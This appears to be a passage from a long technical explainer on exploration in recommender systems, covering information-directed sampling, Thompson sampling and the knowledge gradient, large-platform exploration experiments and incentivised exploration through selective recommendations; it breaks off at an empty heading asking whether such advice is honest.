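Because the regret is squared, an option with half the regret of another needs only a quarter of the information to score equally well. The square comes from a guarantee that Russo and Van Roy prove. If the ratio never exceeds $c$, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{c\,H\,T}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the system's initial beliefs about which option is best. Minimizing the ratio may require choosing at random between two options, but never among more than two.

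### The revealing action

Suppose a customer wants exactly one of ten numbered products, each equally likely. The right product gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The shop can also offer an eleventh item, which gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$ if the customer wants product $\theta$, so the reward is 1/2 for product 1, 1/4 for product 2, and so on down to 1/20 for product 10. This item is never the best choice, but its reward identifies the best choice after one try.

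Thompson sampling and UCB algorithms never offer the product known to be worse. Thompson sampling rules it out because it has no chance of being the best, and UCB because its reward is at most 1/2, while any untested product might have a reward of 1. Both algorithms instead try the ten other products one by one, failing 4.5 times on average, for an average loss of 4.5. With 100 products, the average loss would be 49.5.

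Information-directed sampling offers the eleventh item first. That item has an expected regret of 0.85 and yields 3.32 bits of information, so its ratio of squared regret to information is 0.22. Guessing one of the ten products has an expected regret of 0.9 and yields 0.47 bits, a ratio of 1.73. After one round, the shop knows what the customer wants and loses nothing more, so its total loss stays below 1 however many products there are. The knowledge gradient makes the same choice because one response is enough to change the next decision.

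The eleventh item, though, has an expected payoff of 0.146, compared with 0.1 for a blind guess, so showing it first isn't a sacrifice, and even a greedy system would do it. Showing it is better for the customer both now and later, but because it can't be the best item, Thompson sampling and UCB don't show it.

If the eleventh item's payoff is a tenth as large, offering it becomes a sacrifice, because its expected payoff is about 0.015, well below that of a guess. Information-directed sampling still picks it, with a ratio of 0.29. The customer gives up about 0.085 in the first round, but the average total loss is 0.99 instead of 4.5, so both the shop and the customer gain if the customer stays long enough.

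Russo and Van Roy call their example somewhat contrived. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more familiar one. A robot using Thompson sampling to deliver a package in an unfamiliar building tries one office after another. It never checks the building directory, because a robot that knew the right office would have no reason to. The paper also describes an early experiment in which agents built from language models guessed a secret number code. The agent modelled on information-directed sampling tested all the unknown digits before working out their order, and came closer to the best possible strategy than the agent modelled on Thompson sampling.

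### A mixed assortment for an unknown customer

In another of Russo and Van Roy's models, a shop repeatedly shows a page of products to the same customer. Suppose the page has five slots and there are 20 equally likely types of customer, with products designed for each type. The customer chooses one product, and the shop learns from their review how much they liked it. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would fill all five slots with products for that type.

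Thompson sampling and UCB fill the page with products for a single customer type, because only such a page could be the best one. Each page they try rules out one type. Information-directed sampling fills the page with products for five different types, even though that page can't be the best.

The result is simplest when customers strongly prefer products for their own type. A page for one type then has a 1 in 20 chance of including something the customer wants, and a mixed page has a 5 in 20 chance. Showing mixed pages finds the customer's type within four pages, after an average of 1.5 failures. Showing pages for one type at a time can take up to 20 pages and fails an average of 9.5 times.

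The mixed page doesn't make the customer worse off in expectation, because it is five times as likely to satisfy them today. The shop also learns more from it. A greedy system would show it too. The only better page is one that the shop doesn't yet know how to choose.

This remains true when preferences are weaker. In the model, a product's utility is a random amount plus a bonus $\beta$ if it suits the customer's type. With $\beta = 3$, a page for one type provides an expected 0.15 units more utility than an unsuitable page, and a mixed page provides 0.39 more. When the types are equally likely, the mixed page has the higher expected utility for any positive $\beta$.

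Mixing types on a page leaves the customer worse off today when the shop already has a good idea of the customer's type. Suppose one type has a probability of 60% and the other 19 share the rest equally. With $\beta = 3$, a page for the likely type adds an expected 1.8 units, but a page that mixes it with four others adds only about 1.1. The mixed page is now an exploratory message that gives the customer about 0.7 fewer expected units today. An observer therefore needs to know what the shop believed when it showed a mixed page to tell whether the page left the customer worse off.

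Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2026) conclude in *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* that a mixed page is also the best way to introduce a new product. In their model, neither the shop nor its customers know how good the product is until somebody buys and reviews it. Suppose a page has two slots, and customers choose one of the products shown or buy nothing, with probabilities proportional to each option's attraction. Two established products each have an attraction of 1, the new one has 0.5 until its first review, and buying nothing has 1.

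If the shop shows the new product alone, a third of customers buy it, so the first review takes an average of three customers. The shop makes one sale to them instead of the two it would have made by showing the established pair. If it shows the new product next to an established one, a fifth of customers buy the new product, so the review takes an average of five customers, but the shop loses only a third of a sale compared with showing the established pair. The slower method also delays any benefit from a good new product, but Baek and colleagues prove that it is still better, whatever the numbers, as long as the new product has some chance of being worth keeping on the page permanently.

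Their model assumes an unlimited horizon and a first review that reveals the product's quality exactly. With a short horizon, the shop might do better not to try the new product. They also show that Thompson sampling can test too few new products at a time, that UCB can test too many, and that either algorithm's regret can exceed the minimum by any factor.

### Hiding the customer's favourite

A system can also give too much weight to information. Suppose a shop sells 20 products and can show any number of them. The customer always picks their favourite among those on display and leaves a review equal to its utility, which is 1 for their first choice overall, 1/2 for their second, 1/3 for their third, and so on down to 1/20. The shop knows these numbers but not which product has which utility. It can still get a review of 1 every time by showing all 20 products.

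Now suppose the designer rewards the system for learning about the customer. The system maximises the expected payoff plus 0.3 times the information gain about the customer's full ranking, measured with natural logarithms. In the first round it shows everything and learns which product is the favourite. If it shows everything again, it learns nothing and scores 1. It can score more by hiding the favourite, because the customer's choice then reveals the runner-up.

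| Round | Products hidden | Customer's payoff | Reward for information | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 2 | the favourite | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| 3 | the top two | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| 4 | the top three | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 5 | the top four | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| 6, rejected | the top five | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

In round 6, hiding the top five would score less than 1, so the shop goes back to showing everything. By then it has offered four worse assortments, and the customer has lost 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5, or about 2.7 units. That is nearly as much as if they had left with nothing on three visits. The shop has learned the order of the customer's second to fifth choices, but it will never use that information.

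The result depends heavily on the weight. Below about 0.17, the system wouldn't hide the favourite at all. At 0.5, it would offer 13 worse assortments, at a total loss of 10.7 units. The table follows Russo and Van Roy's account, which slightly understates how much the system would hide. In round 2, the system could score 1.42 instead of 1.38 by also hiding one of the other products at random, because the review would then help show where the chosen product ranks.

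The system's objective includes a reward for knowing the customer's tastes, and for four visits this reward outweighs the payoff from showing everything. To the customer, the objective appears to be to offer products they will like, and the reviews seem to serve that purpose. A customer whose favourite had disappeared would probably assume it was out of stock.

Information-directed sampling avoids this because it counts only information about the best action. The customer's full ranking of the 20 products has an entropy of 42.3 nats, so there is plenty to learn about the customer. But the best action is to show all 20 products whatever the ranking, so its entropy is zero and no response can reduce it. Hiding a product therefore has regret but yields no information about the best action. Under the convention in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), this gives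 hiding a product an infinite information ratio, while showing all 20, which has no regret and yields no such information, has a ratio of zero. The system therefore always shows all 20 products.

This protection depends on which decisions the designer includes in the model. If the shop also used the ranking to decide what to restock, learning which product the customer likes second best would have some value, and hiding the favourite might again be worth considering. But the system would then have to weigh the customer's loss against better restocking decisions, rather than treat knowledge as valuable in itself.

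### The limits of looking one step ahead

The knowledge gradient would never hide the favourite either, because identifying the runner-up doesn't improve the next decision. But considering only the next decision also makes it shortsighted, as with the user who had a 20% chance of being keen on message B. In the example with three products, product 3 had two sales in five trials, for an expected sales rate of 43%. One more sale would raise this only to 50%, and product 3 would need three in a row to match product 1's 60%, so the shop never features it again.

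Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, show that the method can also explore the wrong option. Suppose product C has failed to sell in its only trial and product D has failed in both of its two trials. If all sales rates were equally likely at the start, C now has an expected rate of 1/3 and D of 1/4. Even after another failure, C would still be level with D, so no single response to C can change the shop's choice. A sale of D would raise its expected rate to 2/5 and put it ahead. The knowledge gradient therefore assigns value only to testing D, and with more than five rounds to follow, the shop features D, even though D is less likely to suit the customer and the shop already knows more about it.

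Thompson sampling would send message B to the 20% user 20% of the time, and information-directed sampling would send it a third of the time. Neither method takes into account how many messages remain. Information-directed sampling would send B a third of the time even if it were the user's last message, for an average loss of 5 points and no possible benefit. Russo and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling explores too much when time is short, as when a gambler has fewer plays left than machines to try.

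Information-directed sampling may explore too little when the horizon is long. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) adapted it to problems in which later payoffs count for less and compared it with the exact optimum. One of these problems, a choice between a fair coin and a coin that may be better or worse, has the same structure as the two messages. The optimal policy kept trying the uncertain coin at beliefs where information-directed sampling had already switched to the fair one.

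The knowledge gradient can be fixed by valuing several trials of the same option together. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes a version that finds the number of trials with the highest average value per trial. For the user with the 20% chance, that number is two, and the average value is 0.78 points per trial for each later message. This gives the system a reason to start the trials.

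The repair doesn't help when the system needs a series of different trials. Suppose a customer wants one of 1,024 products, and the shop can send a sample box with equal amounts of any products it chooses. The payoff is the share of the box that the customer wanted. The shop can also send a standard gift whose payoff is always 1/2. A box of 512 products shows which half of the range includes the right one, and nine more boxes are enough to find it. But the first nine boxes don't change the next decision, because the gift still has at least as high an expected payoff as any box. The knowledge gradient therefore gives these boxes no value, and repeating any of them would add nothing. Only a box with a single product could identify the right one immediately, so over a long horizon a shop using the knowledge gradient tests the products one at a time, for an average loss of 511.5. Information-directed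 sampling halves the range each time and has an average loss of 9.

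## Reserving feed space for uncertain videos

A short-video platform has billions of videos, far too many to try on each viewer, and little reason to show a viewer the same one twice. Its recommender learns from past responses and gives most of the feed to videos that already have many, so a new video may never get the views that would show whether people like it. Google tried to fix this on a platform with billions of users by reserving places in the feed for new and little-seen videos. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and much of the work went into designing tests that could detect a benefit at all.

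### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which compares a randomly assigned treatment group that gets the change with a control group that doesn't. When the change is exploration, these tests often show no effect or a drop in engagement. The drop is real, because the treatment group sees videos that the system is less sure about, but the comparison leaves out most of the benefit of exploration.

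A video can take months to reach the people who like it, and few tests run that long. The treatment and control groups also share a catalogue, so if the treatment group's views help the system discover a good video, the system recommends it to the control group too, and the gain doesn't appear as a difference between the groups. In a small test where 5% of users explore the whole catalogue, each new video also gets only a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get if everyone explored.

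The groups usually share a prediction model as well. Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, a study at Meta that gave each user's less-tried topics an exploration bonus. For three weeks, one model learned from everyone's data. The treatment group played more videos than the control group, but its lead shrank. For the next two weeks, each group had a model trained only on its own data, and the lead grew again, to around 0.5%.

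### Splitting the videos as well as the users

Su and colleagues divide both the users and the catalogue between experiment arms. In their "user-corpus co-diverted" design, each arm might get 5% of users and 5% of videos, and users see only the videos in their own arm. What the system learns about videos in one arm therefore can't affect the other, and the ratio of viewers to videos is the same as in a full launch.

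In the control arm, the usual recommender filled every slot. The treatment arm reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive interactions. A separate program nominated candidates similar to what the user had watched, and the usual ranking system ranked them. Once a video had a set number of positive interactions, it could compete only for ordinary slots. Only interactions after that point counted as success, since otherwise a video could have scored well just because the system had promoted it.

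| Positive interactions after the help ended | Period | Change in the number of such videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase stayed at about 50% at the higher thresholds, whereas it would have shrunk if exploration had mainly promoted mediocre videos. Some of the increase occurred because creators in the treatment arm changed their behaviour and made more videos that succeeded. Some of it may also have come from drawing viewers away from other videos, since people have limited time to watch.

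A larger number of successful videos doesn't necessarily make viewers better off, so Su and colleagues ran a second test, with no exploration in either arm. For four weeks, they hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in the treatment arm. The hidden part stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared for everybody. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to how much of the catalogue was hidden.

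Su and colleagues infer from this that a larger catalogue would increase satisfaction, though they note that the effect may level off. This inference is the weakest step in their argument. Hiding videos at random removes established favourites along with obscure videos, so it isn't the reverse of discovering new ones. Neither test traced the effect of the reserved slots through to viewers' satisfaction.

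The co-diverted design also has drawbacks. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rejected it for the image-sharing site Pinterest because splitting every kind of content across three products was too expensive, and a partial catalogue gave misleading results about users and made the site worse for them. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) measured the effect of a test that removes some of the new and little-seen posts. Viewers completed 19.0% fewer new and little-seen stories and 0.5% more established ones.

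Pinterest instead kept one group of users on content that predated the test. Everyone else also got new content, with an equal amount of content removed at random to keep the catalogues the same size. The gain in successful sessions from new content grew by 24% in North America between 2024 and 2025, and by 49% elsewhere. These figures include the value of new content that users would have found without exploration, and other things may have changed between the two years.

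### A neural linear bandit

With reserved slots, someone has to decide how much to explore. Su and colleagues also tested a neural linear bandit, which explores more where its predictions are less certain. It combines a deep neural network, which predicts well but gives no simple measure of its own uncertainty, with linear regression, which does. It works as follows:

1. The network predicts whether user $u$ will watch video $a$ to the end, or close to it. Just before its final output, it represents the pair as a list of 128 numbers, $\phi(u,a)$.
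2. During training, the system builds the matrix $\Sigma = \epsilon I + \sum \phi\phi^\top$, with one term for each past showing. The matrix records which kinds of pairs the system has data on. The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and keeps the calculation stable.
3. After each training run, the system inverts the matrix. Doing this after every response would take too much computing.
4. When a user opens the feed, the system calculates a variance for each candidate video, $v(u,a) = \sigma^2\,\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$. The variance is small if the data include many similar pairs.
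5. The system applies Thompson sampling. It draws a score for each video from a normal distribution with variance $v$, centred on the network's own prediction in log-odds, and ranks the videos by these draws.

Suppose, for simplicity, that $\phi$ recorded only the kind of video. The variance for a kind shown $n$ times would then be $\sigma^2/n$. Google set $\sigma^2$ to 10 so that the variances would roughly match the disagreement among five separately trained models. Suppose a familiar kind of video has 1,000 showings and a predicted completion rate of 60%, and an unfamiliar kind has 40 showings and a predicted rate of 50%. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5 in log-odds, so the unfamiliar video ranks higher about 21% of the time. With 1,000 showings and the same prediction, it would rank higher about 0.2% of the time.

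In a six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each arm, positive interactions with fresh videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how fresh the videos were. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily active users also rose. So this exploration did no visible harm to users, even in an ordinary test. Su and colleagues suggest that people found new interests, and that they like fresh videos on this platform. If the second explanation is right, some of the gain came from correcting a system that had ranked fresh videos too low, and would have appeared even if the system had learned nothing from the responses.

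In a co-diverted test of the bandit, 5.33% more videos passed 100 later interactions within a week, and 5.66% more passed 1,000. The reserved slots produced much larger increases.

### Exploring tastes and exploring quality

A recommender can explore a user's tastes, for example by showing football videos to someone who has never watched any. This mostly helps the same user later. A recommender can also explore an item's quality by showing a new video to people who seem likely to enjoy it, which mostly helps other viewers, the video's creator and the platform.

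The neural linear bandit mostly explored video quality. Its uncertainty was higher for newer videos (a rank correlation of −0.35 with age) and less popular ones (−0.26 with popularity), but was almost unrelated to how active the user was (0.02).

*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-week test on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. To explore users' tastes, the researchers showed some of them videos by creators they hadn't interacted with before, which made up about 6% of the videos they saw. The test had four groups, which differed in whether users saw these exploratory videos and whether the model was trained on the resulting data. The table compares three of the groups with the fourth, which had neither exploratory videos nor a model trained on the data. A "strong connection" means repeated engagement with one creator within a set period.

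| Group | Engagement | Strong connections to creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos, model without the data | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No exploratory videos, model with the data | +0.28% | no significant change |
| Exploratory videos, model with the data | no significant change | +3.50% |

The first row shows the immediate loss from exploration, and the second shows the benefit to users who did not bear that loss. An ordinary test of both effects together would have shown only the third row, where they roughly cancel out. Even exploring individual users' tastes therefore helped other users, because the model learned from everyone.

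When a platform shows a video to learn how good it is, the people who test it hardly benefit from the result, because they have already seen the video. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) note in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that some may consider this burden unfair, since the benefits go mainly to future users. But on a large platform, most viewers also benefit from other people's tests.

Suppose viewers finish 50% of ordinary videos and an average of 40% of untested ones, and the platform needs 1,000 views to judge each new video. Testing 100 videos then takes 100,000 views and loses 10,000 completions. If one of those videos is a hit, and 70% of a million later viewers finish it, the platform gains 200,000 completions. The hit gets ten views for every test view, so a regular viewer who sees that mix loses an average of 0.1 completions on each test video and gains 2 on the ten views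 of hits. Someone who sees one test video and never returns has the same average loss but none of the gain.

Creators gain more directly. At Pinterest, the number of content providers whose share of engagement passed a set threshold rose 99% in a year.

*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Google experiment that reduced the burden on viewers. The system estimates the share of viewers a new video satisfies, and doesn't show the video to anyone whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below this estimate. For example, if 30 of the first 100 viewers were satisfied, and all rates were assumed equally likely at the start, the cut-off is about 21%. The filter reduced exploratory views by 20%, and the number of videos available for ordinary recommendation still rose by 10%. However, a video that satisfies few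 people can still be shown to someone who probably won't like it, because the filter compares each viewer with the video's other viewers and doesn't compare the video with others the viewer could be watching.

Su and colleagues describe the goal of exploration in a feed as increasing the number of successful videos "without compromising user engagement too much". The viewer's enjoyment limits the exploration but is not what it maximises, although to a viewer the feed appears to show the videos they would like best.

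### What the satisfaction measure leaves out

Su and colleagues count someone as a satisfied daily active user if they use the platform that day and have interactions that a model predicts they would call satisfying in a survey. This is a better measure than watch time alone, which also rises when people watch things they regret. Researchers use the word "satisfaction" loosely, however. For example, *NEXT* (2026), which tested a video recommender on a platform with about 100 million users, reports a 0.53% rise in watch time under the heading of user satisfaction.

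A rise in satisfied daily active users shows that more people are coming back and watching videos they probably like. It doesn't show whether any particular person is better off, because gains for some users can hide losses for others. It also leaves out what people wanted to do with their time. Someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and enjoyed two hours of videos counts as satisfied, even if they had planned to sleep. The case of the sleep reminders involves the same conflict. The count also falls when someone succeeds in using the platform less, as they intended.

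### When more exploration stops helping

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* defines a user as saturated at exploration level $E$ if a little more exploration would not increase their expected utility $U$:

$$\frac{\partial\, E[U \mid E]}{\partial E} \le 0.$$

The study used old records from 6,040 MovieLens users and 1,000 users of the music site Last.fm. It measured exploration by the variety of the recommendations that four standard methods would have made. It measured utility indirectly, for example by whether the item a user chose next was on the recommended list. More variety often brought no improvement, and for one method on Last.fm it made the results steadily worse. Users with short histories reached saturation earlier.

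If that last finding holds, it is a problem, because learning about a user is most valuable early on. But the evidence is weak. Nobody in the study received the recommendations, and people rarely choose something they haven't come across, so the measure favours familiar items. *NEXT* relies on live tests for this reason. The result for short histories could also be partly an artefact, because the study places a user's saturation point at the first step where average utility fails to rise, which can easily happen by chance with only a few records.

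In *Exploration on Demand*, Bianchi (2025) found a similar pattern with a setting that lets users turn exploration on. Among users with histories of 50 films, 61% to 73% preferred the more exploratory list, compared with 38% to 48% of users with histories of 10. But a language model simulated all 300 users, and the recommendations almost never included films that the real users had rated highly.

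There is also a theoretical reason to limit exploration. *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (Karzand and Bresler, 2025) studies a model in which the system can recommend each item to a user only once, so it must keep finding new ones. When the horizon is short, the best algorithm still leaves some preferences unlearned by design.

### When users' variety does the exploring

A greedy system can get stuck, like the shop that stopped featuring product 3 after five trials. Even if product 3 would sell best, sales of product 1 keep matching the shop's estimate, so the shop never discovers its mistake. Slivkins and colleagues call such a false but self-confirming picture a decoy. They prove that, for any finite set of possible payoff patterns, a greedy system risks getting stuck forever if a decoy exists and otherwise learns to choose well.

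Differences between users can prevent this. Suppose a system has two options, and the payoff of each depends on a user's characteristics $X$. Even if its estimates are wrong, it will probably show one option to some users and the other option to the rest, so it keeps learning about both. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call the condition for this covariate diversity:

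$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(E\big[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top w \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0 > 0 \quad \text{for every } w.$$

$w$ is the difference between the system's estimates for the two options, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for users who would get the first one. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is positive only if those users differ in every relevant way. The condition therefore requires each option to reach a varied group of users, however wrong the estimates are. If it holds and payoffs are linear in $X$, the greedy system's regret grows only logarithmically with time, the best possible rate. Bastani and colleagues also cite a comparison on 524 datasets in which the greedy method beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

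A video platform's users vary widely, but it has far more than two options, so a greedy system may still succeed but isn't guaranteed to. The condition also fails if payoffs include a constant that is the same for every user, such as a video's general quality. If the system's estimate of that quality is far too low, it shows the video to nobody and gets no data to correct the estimate. Natural variety among users is therefore a better substitute for exploring tastes than for exploring the quality of new videos.

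An operator may not know in advance whether its users are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts out greedy and keeps checking whether the data on each option are varied enough for its estimates to improve. It starts exploring deliberately only if the data aren't varied enough.

Better predictions can also reduce the need for exploration. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that Pinterest's models underrated new content because they relied too heavily on past engagement. One remedy was to randomly hide some engagement figures during training, so that the models learned to rely more on the content itself. On one part of the site, improving the information used in ranking increased engagement with little-seen content by 18.5%. A separate pool of promising new items added 16.9%. A simple bonus for items with few views added only 3.1%, and replacing that bonus with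 a neural linear method added another 5.3%.

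## Persuading users to try options for the benefit of later users

A video feed decides what plays next, but a driver can ignore a navigation app's route, and a traveller can book a different hotel from the one recommended. A platform that only gives advice can explore unfamiliar options only if its users agree to try them, but each user wants the option that looks best now and would rather let others try the unfamiliar ones.

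*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) sets out this problem, now called incentivised exploration. One of its examples is the navigation app Waze, whose president had admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. In the paper's model, users arrive one at a time, choose once and never return. The platform sees every result and aims to maximise the average payoff across all users. It can't order or pay users to try an option, so it can influence them only through what it tells them.

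### An option that looks worse

Suppose option A is worth 1 or 0 to everybody, with equal probability, and option B is worth 2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Their expected values are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first user picks A, and the platform learns what A is worth.

If the platform publishes this result, the second user tries B only if A was worthless. If A is worth 1, nobody ever tries B, even though B has a 20% chance of being worth twice as much.

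Now suppose the platform keeps the result to itself and only recommends an option, following a rule that users know. It recommends B whenever A is bad, and also on a share $q$ of the occasions when A is good. For a user who is told to try B, the probability that A is good is

$$\frac{0.5\,q}{0.5 + 0.5\,q} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

This is also A's expected value for that user. The user does best to follow the advice as long as that value is no more than B's expected value of 0.4, so $q$ can be as high as two thirds. At that limit, the second user tries B with probability 5/6, compared with 1/2 if the platform publishes the result.

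If the platform sends a user to B when A is good, that user gives up a certain 1 for an expected 0.4, a loss of 0.6. Each later user gains an average of 0.2, because there is a 20% chance that B is worth 2 and the platform can recommend it instead of A. The gains to three later users offset the loss, so the trial raises the total expected value if there are at least four.

The scheme works because users know the rule but can't see past results. A recommendation to try B is a sign that A may be worthless, and at the limit A is worthless for 60% of these recommendations. Users who could see A's result would refuse the other 40%.

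If A is good and the platform didn't advise the second user to try B, it can send the third user to B. When the third user is told to try B, there is a 50% chance that the platform already knows B is worth 2, which more than compensates for the risk of being the first to test it. The platform therefore knows the value of both options by the time the fourth user arrives.

| User | Expected payoff with no information | If the platform publishes results | With recommendations only |
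|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Fourth and later | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Recommendations produce a higher total than publication if there are at least six users.

The same reasoning covers payoffs of any size. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the true payoffs and $\mu_B$ the expected payoff of B before anyone has tried it. A user follows a recommendation of B if

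$$E\big[(R_B-R_A)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{B is known to be better}\}\big] \ge E\big[(R_A-\mu_B)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the user is the first to try B}\}\big].$$

The left side is what the user gains from the platform's knowledge, and the right side is what the user loses by being the test case. Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy sends the second user to B if A's payoff was low, the third if it was somewhat higher, and so on, because users lose less by trying B when A is poor. The number of users who might be the first to try B has a limit that doesn't depend on how many users follow. As the number of users grows, the average payoff therefore approaches what the platform would achieve if it could give users orders.

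In the paper's example, A's payoff is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 5, and B's any value between −5 and 5. Users who could see A's payoff would try B only if A's payoff was below 0. If users see only a recommendation, the second user tries B whenever A's payoff is below 1. By the paper's calculation, the third user tries B for payoffs up to 3.23 and the fourth for all the rest, but this leaves out the chance that B has already proved worse than A. Including that chance lowers the third user's limit to about 2.46, and B is certain to have been tried only after the sixth user.

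All this assumes that users know their place in line. If they know nothing about it, the platform's task is much easier, because each user expects the average payoff and so wants what the platform wants. Users may also have partial knowledge. For example, drivers may know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. The best policy then has only the first driver in each period explore.

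### Starting with a few users

In *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner (2017) study a product that nobody would try without a recommendation. They call it "spam" when the platform recommends a product it hasn't yet found to be good.

Suppose a new film has a 40% chance of being good, and people think it worth their time only if the chance is at least 50%. Through its research, the platform can identify a quarter of good films, and it never mistakes a bad film for a good one. It therefore has a 10% chance of identifying this film as good, in which case it recommends the film to everyone. If the research finds nothing, the platform can still recommend the film to a third of its users. Anyone who gets a recommendation then has exactly a 50% chance of seeing a good film, so they watch it. If the platform recommended the film to everyone whatever its research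 found, the recommendation would give users no information and nobody would watch.

The best policy starts with little spam, because almost nobody has seen the film just after its release and users have little reason to think that a recommendation reflects real knowledge. As time passes, it becomes more likely that the platform has received good news, so it can send more spam and users will still follow its recommendations. If good news still doesn't come, the platform becomes pessimistic about the film and stops. The platform could never begin spamming without some research or a few fans who watch everything.

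The scheme also depends on the platform knowing how much users give up to try an option. Che and Hörner report that if the value of users' time varies widely and the platform can't observe it, the best policy can be to tell everyone the truth and never send spam.

### Noisy results and many options

A single round of this problem is a case of Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender who will know more than the receiver chooses a rule in advance for what to reveal, to influence what the receiver does. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) compares the sender to a prosecutor who decides which evidence to seek, knowing that the judge will interpret it rationally. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) extends the connection to rounds with several users at once, whose choices can affect one another.

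Real payoffs are noisier than those in the two-option example. One good meal, for instance, doesn't show whether a restaurant is good. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, handle noisy payoffs and more than two options by hiding a few exploratory recommendations among many for the option that currently looks best. Users can't tell whether a recommendation is exploratory, but they follow it because it is probably for the option that currently looks best.

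With $m$ options, $T$ users and a gap of $\Delta$ between the average payoffs of the best and second-best options, their algorithm keeps regret to at most

$$c_P + c_0 \min\left\{\frac{m}{\Delta}\log T,\; \sqrt{mT\log T}\right\}.$$

An ordinary bandit algorithm, which chooses the options itself, has a similar limit without the first term. Since $c_P$ doesn't grow with the number of users, the need for consent makes little difference in the very long run. But $c_P$ depends on users' prior beliefs and can be arbitrarily large. It roughly measures how hard it is to get someone to try an option that looks bad, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options.

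Mansour and colleagues also show how to take any bandit algorithm and hide its choices in this way. Slivkins gives a simple version for two options. With probability $\varepsilon$, the platform recommends whatever the algorithm wants to test, and otherwise it recommends the option that looks best. Let $G$ be B's expected advantage over A, given what the platform knows, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Users will follow every recommendation if

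$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{3}\,E[\max(G,0)].$$

This rule is much more cautious than necessary in the two-option example. With payoffs halved to fit the scale, $G$ is 0.2 when A is bad and negative when A is good, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/30. When A is good, the platform would therefore send fewer than one user in 30 to B, although it could persuade two in three to go.

Thompson sampling can avoid much of this delay. According to *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023), earlier hiding methods could multiply regret by an exponentially large factor, while users will follow the recommendations of unmodified Thompson sampling once the platform has enough initial data. Slivkins points out that the platform must still collect that initial data another way.

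### When advice is not enough

Users will never try some options, whatever the system recommends. Suppose A is worth 1 or 0.5, instead of 1 or 0, and B still averages 0.4. B now looks worse than A whatever A turns out to be worth. The second user knows this and refuses to try B. The third user knows that the second refused, so a recommendation of B can't be based on anyone's experience with it, and they and everyone after them refuse too. Slivkins proves more generally that no recommendation policy can get users to try B if no set of results from A could make B look better. This can happen even when B has a good chance of being the best option, and having more users doesn't help.

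Payments can overcome this obstacle. In a 2014 model by Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, as Mansour and colleagues describe it, the platform offers to pay users for taking the option it recommends, so it doesn't have to hide anything. In the original example, a user who knows that A is worth 1 would want a payment of 0.6 to try B. A is worth 1 half the time, so an open offer would cost the platform 0.3 on average.

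A platform that paid the second user and kept A's result secret could get that user to try B every time for only 0.1, the difference between the two options' averages. The user loses the other 0.2 by having to choose without knowing A's result. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a platform with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second user and rely on advice for the rest.

Online platforms rarely pay people to explore. One reason, according to Che and Hörner, is that a platform can't easily check whether someone it paid to stream a film watched it. Payment can also distort the data. Mansour and colleagues note that paying patients to join a medical trial may attract poorer patients, and discounts on a new service may attract people who care most about price. They add that money doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome in a trial. But paid users know they are helping the platform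 and get something for it, while someone who loses 0.6 by following a recommendation gets nothing and will probably never find out.

### Is the advice honest?

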